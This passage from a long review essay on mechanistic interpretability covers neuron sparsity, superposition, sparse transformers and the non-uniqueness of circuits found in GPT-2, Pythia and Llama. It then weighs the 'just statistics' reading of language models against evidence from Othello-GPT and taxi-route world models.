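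Tigges and colleagues justify this restriction with another experiment. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The 92.2% also depends on what one counts. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, recalculated the share of active neurons the model has to keep:

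| Counting rule | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Chosen experts only | 7.8% |
| The same neurons kept, with the shared expert counted | about 18% |
| All neurons ranked together, for the same 2.9% rise in loss | 12% |

inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was smaller in other families, sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite. A larger model can therefore use a smaller percentage of its neurons and still have a circuit for a single token that is too large for anyone to read.

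The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups as within the router's. No one has tested whether this applies to Goodfire's model.

Bushnaq's complaint about autoencoders applies here too. In a strong model, even a 2.9% rise in loss could cancel the improvement from a good deal of training. The figure is also an average, and removing weak activations might raise the loss mostly on a few difficult tokens.

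### Critics and replies

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions online and sharp criticism from some researchers. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

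The November paper answers part of Potts's objection because it contains experiments that could have failed, but it does little to answer Hilton's. Researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. The five unexplained MLP layers that recall athletes' sports illustrate this difference.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different problem. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on the unusual text where an explanation is most needed, so this critic wants tests on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

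### What remains of superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features could share two neurons, with one feature raising both and the other raising the first and lowering the second, all by equal amounts. Each neuron responds to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and the features' directions are at right angles. This is one of three such cases given in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A rotation would separate the two features, so learned features could be useful even if superposition were rare.

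Superposition may also occur in some parts of a model and not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons and must carry information between all the layers. She doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a method that breaks a model's weights into components and found fewer active MLP components than neurons. Her view would explain why neurons make compact circuits while entries of the residual stream don't. Her argument is mostly theoretical, though, and concerns typical models that are close to full capacity.

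*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives experimental evidence that compression can produce superposition. The researchers trained a five-layer model on children's stories. The model had a very wide MLP layer in which only a few neurons could be active at once. When they trained an ordinary, denser MLP to imitate this layer, the features became superposed. The experiment shows how superposition can arise, but it doesn't measure how much of it a large commercial model contains.

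### Training models to have readable parts

Researchers can train a model so that its own parts are easy to interpret, instead of searching for the right units in a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They forced most weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections.

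One of their tasks was to close a string in Python code with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One detects a quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. People can follow this circuit connection by connection, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

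Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability. Nobody is likely to build a leading chatbot this way, and a small sparse model may not use the same mechanisms as a large dense one. Gao and colleagues had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

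Korznikov and colleagues restrict which neurons are active instead of which weights exist. In their model, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction, and the neurons scored 43% higher on automated interpretability than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. Researchers can also use the model to test feature-finding methods, because its neurons are the units those methods should find. Transcoders recovered the neurons' directions with 52.6% higher cosine similarity than autoencoders did. This test doesn't show whether neurons are the right units in other models, since this model was designed to make them so.

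### A measurement that could decide

The simulation test by Tigges and colleagues comes closest to settling the dispute, but they replaced one neuron at a time. In a decisive version, researchers would write a short description of every unit in a circuit, predict all the activations from the descriptions, insert the predictions together and measure how much of the behaviour survives. They would run this test on neurons and on transcoder features in the same model, with equal numbers of units and with texts chosen in advance. They would exclude both the error terms that correct the transcoders' mistakes and any weak neuron activations that the descriptions don't cover. The better unit would be whichever preserves more of the behaviour with descriptions of the same length.

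Superposition in MLP layers needs a different test. If it matters there, later layers must read signals from combinations of neurons that look unrelated when examined individually. Removing weak activations should then harm predictions on text that requires rare knowledge more than the average loss suggests, and restoring the right combination should reverse the harm. Inneratom-ai has announced a study that will label neurons to check the 90% figure. Those labels can test whether Cammarata's count holds up under someone else's rules, but not whether later layers use such combinations.

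## Whether a behaviour has one circuit, and whether circuits predict errors

Researchers usually look for one circuit per task, whether it is made of heads, neurons or learned features, and accept it if its faithfulness is high. This makes sense only if few other circuits would score as well and a high score means that the circuit behaves like the model. Work published since 2024 gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

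### Early warnings

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, held six published circuits to three strict standards:

- On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to get the higher score.
- Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be unrelated to those of the full model.
- Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections on random paths, which the researchers added for comparison.

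| Circuit | Matches the model | Leaves nothing behind | Has no spare connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that engineers wrote into the weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Induction, in a very small model | no | yes | yes |
| Completing Python documentation, in a very small model | no | no | yes |
| Picking a name, in GPT-2 small | no | no | no |
| Predicting a later year, in GPT-2 small | no | no | no |

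Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than most random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's connections, so they clearly captured something real. But removing either GPT-2 circuit by substituting values from altered prompts did more damage than replacing everything in the model this way. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of its quality by itself.

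Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers measure them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the name circuit's score changed when the researchers ablated connections instead of whole components. It fell when they used values from other individual prompts instead of averages, and rose when they averaged over more prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a faithfulness of 0.956 with average values and 0.644 with values from individual prompts for the same 26 heads, so the circuit would pass a threshold of 0.8 only with average values.

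Even with a fixed method, several circuits may share the best score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple true-or-false functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

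*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem using an even smaller network. The input is 0 or 1, two parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. With B set to zero, A still always gives the right output, and with A set to zero, B does too. A alone, B alone and the pair are therefore all perfectly faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the true mechanism, and leaves a tie between A and B.

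A different experiment rules out both single-route circuits. Suppose the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1. The network now outputs 1, but a circuit with only B would output 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A. The right intervention is obvious here because the two routes are known, but in a language model nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

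### Two subgraphs for the name task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find competing circuits in GPT-2. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections, each leading from one component's output to another's input. Their search leaves the weights alone and learns a probability of keeping each connection. It minimises a sum of four terms:

error on the task + λ₁ × share of connections kept + λ₂ × penalty if the remaining connections can do the task + λ₃ × overlap

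The last term is new. Once the search has found one subgraph, the researchers run it again with

overlap = sum of the keep-probabilities of connections in the earlier subgraph / number of connections in the model

A penalty on reusing connections now steers the search towards a different way to do the task. The test of each subgraph is strict because all connections outside it carry zeros instead of average values.

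For the task of choosing "Mary" over "John", Chen and colleagues found these two subgraphs:

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the subgraph alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The two subgraphs share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random subgraphs of the same sizes would share only about 46. On eight other benchmarks, mostly about grammatical agreement, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5% to 11%, and each subgraph was more than 91% accurate.

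The subgraphs diverge even without the penalty. When the researchers ran the search 20 times without it, changing only the random starting point, all 20 subgraphs shared only 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one. With the penalty, they shared 11 of 7,382. An older method, which tests connections one by one, also gave different circuits when the researchers changed the arbitrary order in which it tested the heads within a layer.

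The circuits were more consistent when they had to meet a stricter goal. With a third method, the minimum overlap between any two circuits for the name task was only 6% when they had to choose the right name, but 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Some of the variety therefore exists because choosing between two names is easy.

### Three connections that do most of the task

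The 11 connections common to all 20 subgraphs were still more than 90% accurate by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched these 11 for the smallest set that worked and found a chain of three connections, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time:

token embeddings → first MLP layer → values of head 10.7 → output

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two, or all three, lowered it to about 31%. A simple chain would behave differently, since cutting one link should do as much harm as cutting two. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable. The three do matter as a group, because a search that could use none of them never got above 80% on the full task. But when the researchers separated the prompts by which name comes first, the search found good subgraphs for each set without using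 any of the three.

Head 10.7 is a surprising part of a circuit for this task, because in the intact model it attends to "Mary", the correct answer, and lowers its logit. The chain supplies the head's values but not its queries or keys, so the head presumably attends to all words equally. If it lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it will lower "John", which occurs twice, about twice as much as "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this explanation is right, the three connections solve the task by counting names.

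Chen and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for why there are so many circuits. If the model behaves approximately linearly, the right name's lead over the wrong one is a sum of contributions from many connections. Suppose four connections contribute 3, 1, 2 and 2. The first two add up to 4, and so do the last two, although the two pairs share no connections. The number of subsets grows so fast with model size that many must have nearly equal sums. The sums needn't match exactly, because any lead above zero gives the right answer. Under these assumptions, they prove that there are several faithful circuits with little overlap.

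### Whether the intact model uses them

The proof shows that subgraphs can exist without describing how the model normally works. Chen and colleagues argue that their subgraphs are already active normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. But their figures are hard to reconcile with two complete circuits running side by side. Without subgraph A, GPT-2 still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections, yet its accuracy falls to 46.2%. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or parts of the model outside B interfere with it unless they are set to zero.

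The search is also a kind of training, because it adjusts thousands of switches until the remaining parts give the right answer. It may combine those parts in ways the intact model never does. A better test would check whether a subgraph responds to interventions as the full model does. In the original study of the name circuit, reversing the signal for where "John" first occurred made the model prefer the wrong name. The three-connection chain couldn't reproduce this effect because it doesn't contain the heads that carry the signal.

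In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model should then repeat the target. Four versions of the task each used words from a different frequency range in the training text, and a fifth mixed the ranges. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per version in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

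If rare and common words need different mechanisms, connections found only with rare words should help mainly with rare words. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that the circuits for all five versions shared, and added connections from one version's circuit that this core lacked. They then calculated

transfer = average gain in accuracy on the other versions / gain in accuracy on its own version

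In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own version and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred.

| Model | Overlap, same version | Overlap, different versions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
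| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

Repeating the search on the same version changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another version did. In the largest model, any two circuits differed in most of their connections, but the differences barely affected which words the circuit could copy. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from a large set of interchangeable subgraphs.

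To check that the test would report low transfer when mechanisms differ, they also trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models relied on attention heads for copying and on MLP layers for the table. Transfer between circuits for the two rules was about zero (-6%), while circuits from repeated searches for the same rule worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts. The test can therefore tell different mechanisms apart, at least in small models that rely on clearly separate parts.

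The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the answer matched the prompt that supplied the vector at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism, because the swap worked best near the end of the network, where the vector already contains the answer and would carry it over no matter how earlier layers had found it.

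#### Keeping connections or whole components

The usual way of running a circuit would have made the transfer tests much less informative. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. For example, if a circuit contains one connection from a head to a later MLP layer, the head can also send information to every other later component. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. Their alternative, edge-level evaluation, keeps only the connections that the search selected.

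For the core shared by all five versions, the source-level test gave an accuracy 22 percentage points higher than the edge-level test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect in the source-level test, because that test restores the connections the circuit is missing.

#### What this implies for GPT-2

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test the GPT-2 subgraphs, which overlap far less than any of the Pythia circuits, so the two results may have different causes. The Pythia study gives three possible reasons for finding different circuits: the search is unstable, many small subgraphs can represent the same computation, or the model has several independent routes to the answer. Its evidence supports the first two but does not settle the third. The results cover only whole heads and layers, so the model might still use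 different features within the same component for rare and common words.

For now, the safest reading of *All Circuits Lead to Rome* is that a faithful subgraph does not identify the mechanism. To show that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for the name task, researchers would need evidence like that which Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their two-cue models, where ablating one group of parts disabled one rule but not the other.

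### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

An account of how a model works should also explain its errors. The original account of the name circuit correctly predicted that GPT-2 small would struggle when both names are repeated, but the researchers had designed those prompts to cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues studied errors on ordinary prompts for the task, where GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 884 of 100,000 sentences.

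Researchers measured how often a circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the original 26 heads agreed with the model on 99.5% of its correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. On the other 84.8% of errors, the circuit chose the right name. Three automatically discovered circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, although the search methods were designed to match all the model's probabilities, not just its correct answers.

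An overall agreement score hides how poorly a circuit reproduces errors, because errors are rare. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of all sentences while reproducing none of its errors. Rarity doesn't fully explain why circuits miss errors, though. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the prompts used in the circuit search wrong, yet the circuit containing 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. Giving errors half the total weight in a search on the name task raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

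In many of the model's errors, a small change in the logits would reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama-3.1 8B on the same science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 54.9% of the errors but only 46.7% of these close correct answers. The circuit was unreliable whenever the model was nearly undecided, whether or not its answer was correct. On the name task, every circuit still did worse on errors. Other tasks had exceptions, such as completing Python documentation, where one automatically discovered circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

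#### Finding what the name circuit lacked

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the original name circuit. They searched for heads that would make it reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers, and added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind never raised the share of reproduced errors above 41.3%.

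The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original did not. Many of these involved the object being given away. The added heads read words such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", and their output changed the signal from the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When the researchers inserted this changed signal into the original circuit, it chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they replaced the object information in the larger circuit with that for "snack", it chose the right name on 107 of the 137. Holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during this replacement eliminated 68 of those corrections.

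In a second mechanism, five heads in the first layer changed the keys that later heads computed at the correct name. The name movers then attended less to that name, and the negative name movers, which lower its logit, attended to it more. Inserting these keys alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

The original account was therefore right about the main heads, which also produce many of the errors, but it left out some of what influences them. The object word doesn't affect which name occurs twice, so nobody could have predicted these mistakes from the rule "give the name that occurs once". The enlarged circuit that repairs this omission is much harder to describe, and it covers only this task. Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object words causes the errors.

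### Circuits that fail when the prompt changes

A circuit can also be too broad. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks that Llama-3.1 8B handles differently. One was addition. The other was remembering which item is in which box. For example, a prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model then has to name what box D holds. They searched for one circuit for each task and one for an equal mixture, each with 5% of the model's connections:

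| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | -0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for that task. Of its connections, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only its faithfulness scores might think the two tasks use the same mechanism.

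A model might use different circuits for variants of a single task without researchers noticing. To check, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not what the model had to do. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction only for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

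Repeating a sequence, the task closest to the copying that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, transferred in both directions in all 9 pairs, but the name task did so in only 3 of 21. The two studies are therefore consistent, because copying may have one mechanism that works for any words, while the model handles different versions of the name task in partly different ways. Franco and colleagues had already found that the order of the names matters.

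Comparing structure would have revealed little of this. The typical overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred only one way, and 45% for pairs that failed in both directions.

Some failed transfers are not evidence of a separate mechanism. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only when the loss exceeded the variation they got by resampling the test prompts, but that doesn't show how much the circuit would change if the search were repeated. They propose first grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter on each one, then finding a circuit for each group. The circuits for different groups differed in which prompts they explained. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing.

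### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar check, because several of them produce explanations even for networks with random weights. It cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers and searches found circuits in random toy networks. These networks have learned nothing, so the explanations can't describe a learned mechanism.

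The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a test with this few networks can still meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper's own experiments apply this test to probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes trained on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews well above chance at every layer. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Random layers don't erase the differences between words, so a probe can presumably still learn which words occur in positive reviews. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes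 trained on BERT's middle layers did better than those trained on the randomised versions.

Researchers can answer narrower questions with other controls, such as randomising one block of the network, rotating its activations, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained checkpoint. In a test on Pythia-160M, researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them. A probe could estimate the location of places from the embeddings alone with an R² of about 0.45. The random layers lowered this to 0.38, and the trained model's last layers did significantly better than 0.38. The trained layers therefore add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

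A useful control for *All Circuits Lead to Rome* would be to run the subgraph search on a randomised GPT-2. If the search also found subgraphs that solve the name task there, the 100% accuracy of subgraphs A and B would reflect the search more than the model. Chang and Bergen ran a similar control for their bigram subnetworks and found weaker versions in a model with random weights.

Beating random networks is a weak test, though, as the paper acknowledges, and it can't be used to choose between two circuits from the same trained model. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, along with how much the results vary between searches, datasets and ablation methods. For the name task, a researcher would publish all 20 subgraphs and the connections they share instead of a single diagram.

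## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they say about "just statistics"

The table compares the cases. "Stored from training" refers to what the weights must already contain for the mechanism to work. In the last column, "strong" means interventions changed the model's output as the account predicts, and "partial" means an important step is still disputed or untested.

| Case | What heads do | What MLP layers do | Stored from training | Main models tested | Causal evidence |
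|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token sequences | little | first layer turns a token towards its likely successor | which token tends to follow which | GPT-2, Pythia | partial: removal ruins the output, perhaps by breaking later layers |
| Induction | find an earlier match, copy what followed | supply a constant signal in one small model | the matching rule, no particular sequence | GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 | strong for copying, weak for few-shot learning |
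| Picking a name | mark the repeated name, copy the other | first layer prepares the names, later ones unexplained | a rule about repeated names | GPT-2 small, Pythia | strong for the main heads, but the circuit misses most errors |
| A later year | carry the start year to the end | raise the logits of later years | number order, perhaps typical durations | GPT-2 small | strong in this model, thin elsewhere |
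| Recalling a fact | carry the relation, extract the answer | add attributes to the subject | the facts | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama, Qwen | strong for the route, weak for where a fact is stored |
| Two-step answers | mostly left out of the graphs | link city to state and state to capital | each link, and some shortcuts | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B | strong on the prompts studied |
| Planned rhymes | carry the rhyme forward | turn the rhyme into candidate words | which words rhyme | Haiku, Gemma, Qwen3, Llama | partial: models differ on where the plan sits |
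| Addition | bring the numbers together | add them | digit sums, rough ranges | Haiku, Llama 3, GPT-J | strong for the parts, partial for the method |
| Line breaks | count characters, compare with the width | weigh the space left against the next word | token lengths | Haiku, partly Llama and Gemma | strong in Haiku, partial elsewhere |

Some of these ratings call for caution because they depend on the work of one or two teams. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that groups of neuroscientists got different results from the same brain-imaging data and research question. Similar disagreements have arisen among the many teams that have studied the name task in GPT-2 small.

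### Moving information and transforming it

In nearly every row, attention heads move information to the position where it is used, and MLP layers transform it. The architecture partly guarantees this. Only attention heads can read another position, so any mechanism that combines two tokens must use them to move information. It is more informative that heads so often do little else, since the architecture also allows them to compute.

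Attention heads sometimes compute. In the line-break circuit, heads add up token lengths and compare the total with the line width. MLP layers do similar work in the circuits for addition and for predicting later years. Some heads also store facts. An MLP layer can matter without transforming anything specific to the prompt, as when it supplies only a constant signal to an induction circuit.

The division also comes partly from the researchers' methods. The team that found the name circuit left all the MLP layers running, so its account consists of heads. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so the Dallas account consists almost entirely of features that stand in for MLP layers. An empty cell in the table may mean that a component does nothing, or that nobody looked at it closely. The division is a good first guess about a new circuit, but researchers still have to test it.

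### Procedures, heuristics and mixtures

Two questions help to sort the cases: whether a mechanism works on inputs the model can't have seen, and what its mistakes look like.

Induction is the clearest example of a general procedure, because it works on random tokens. Line breaking is another, since the boundary heads respond to the space left on a line across a wide range of line widths. The estimates of that space are rough, though, and an unexpected "@@" can disrupt the count.

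A mechanism can be general and still follow the wrong rule. The name circuit works with any pair of names, and the year circuit works in sentences about prices as well as wars, but neither uses much of the sentence's meaning.

Factual recall is most like a lookup table, while two-step answers and rhymes combine stored items in a general way. Addition is the hardest to classify because single neurons follow rules about ranges and remainders, but groups of them compute something close to an exact sum.

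Beckmann and Queloz recommend classifying mechanisms rather than models. They argue that a language model may contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised fragments of text through shallow correlations to compact rules, so it is more useful to ask which of these carries out a given task. Several cases support them. Haiku has both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and a route through Texas, and it adds numbers by a rough path and a precise one at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that this mixture makes a model harder to trust, since it is unclear from a correct answer which kind of mechanism produced it.

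### True of the training, silent about the mechanism

As a description of training, "just statistics" is correct about the main stage. Developers fit the model to the statistics of text, and those statistics determine much of what it learns, including whether induction heads form. Barez and colleagues recall that in 2015 researchers were already finding neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks and line lengths, though recurrent networks have quite a different architecture from transformers. Tracking such things apparently helps a model predict ordinary text, whatever its architecture.

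The training data don't determine how the model computes its answer. Toy networks trained on modular sums may use the Clock method, the Pizza method or plain memorisation, depending on their architecture and weight decay. Saying that Haiku learned to add from text statistics explains where the ability came from, but not how it adds.

Emily Bender's argument about form and meaning is a separate matter, and a diagram of heads and neurons alone can't refute it. Beckmann and Queloz try to connect the two debates. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. The feature activates on descriptions of the bridge in different languages and on pictures of it. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

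Some philosophers define a representation by its causal role, and require that the system use it in a way that explains the system's success. The bridge feature meets much of that definition. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum shows that it can control the output, as a strong edit to a stored fact can, but is weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. People who think that meaning requires more than a causal role will not be persuaded by either result.

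### Stored steps, not stored answers

Beckmann and Queloz trace the look-up reading to a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block (1981). Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that seems intelligent because it has a huge table with a suitable reply to every possible input. The look-up reading treats a language model as a compressed and somewhat more flexible Blockhead.

The "just statistics" view explains more than its critics tend to admit. Models can reproduce passages of training text word for word. Their first layer works much like a table of token pairs, and recalling a single fact may be little more than a look-up.

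The "just statistics" reading fails when a model produces an answer it can't have stored. For example, models continue sequences of random tokens, and they output "Sacramento" or "February" when researchers swap in a different state or sum partway through the computation.

In such cases the model uses stored steps rather than a stored answer. An invented example shows why this can be more efficient. Suppose a model has to name the capital, governor and largest city of the state that each of 1,000 cities is in. Storing every answer directly takes 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 links. Storing each city's state, and three facts about each of 50 states, takes 1,000 + 3 × 50 = 1,150. The saving grows with every further question. A real model can use both arrangements, as the direct link from Dallas to Austin shows, but training may favour steps that many prompts can share because they need fewer links.

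Each step in answering the Dallas question can fairly be called a look-up, but a table doesn't explain why the output of one look-up becomes the input of the next. If "look-up" also covers that link, and an induction head's comparison of two tokens that never appeared together in training, then it means only "uses learned weights", and the look-up reading is the same as the training reading.

### Shallow rules, a board game and a map of New York

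The shallow-rules reading is the hardest to dismiss. On this reading, a model does more than retrieve text, but the rest of what it does is apply associations that usually work. The arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B are good evidence for this, and so are the mistakes made by the name and year circuits.

Further support comes from models trained on games and maps, where the world has a definite state that a model can get right or wrong. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these, a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on discs that may have changed colour several times. The model was trained only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules,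 and learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Another version was trained without all games that open with one particular move, out of the four possible. It did nearly as well on those games, so it had not simply memorised them.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. They altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a disc of the other colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. This is much better evidence than a successful probe alone, because it shows the model's predictions depend on the representation of the board.

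*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report published on the forum LessWrong in 2024, examined how the model computes what is on each square. The researchers found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, a rule might apply only when a player has just moved to a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model had also learned one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had learned only the rules.

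These two results are compatible, although people often cite them against each other. The interventions show that the model represents the board and uses that representation, while the later analysis concerns how the model computes it. The same distinction applies to the helix for sums in GPT-J. If Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics, those heuristics together produce a mostly accurate board.

However, a model whose outputs are mostly correct can still have learned a badly flawed picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but did poorly on two stricter tests. The first was whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction. The second was whether, after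 two routes that end at different junctions, it allows some continuation for one that it rejects for the other. A map reconstructed from a model's routes included streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others. When the researchers forced detours on the models, the routes got much worse.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello models. The one trained on random legal games did well, but the one trained on championship games did not, perhaps because strong players reach a much narrower range of positions. A model may therefore represent the world reliably only where its training text was varied enough.

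These tests measure behaviour, so they don't reveal what the taxi models compute. A model with a real but faulty internal map could fail them as badly as one with no map. The results do show that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent model of the world, though people often infer one from it. GPT-2 small's trouble with sentences that repeat both names is a milder example of the same gap between prediction and coherence.

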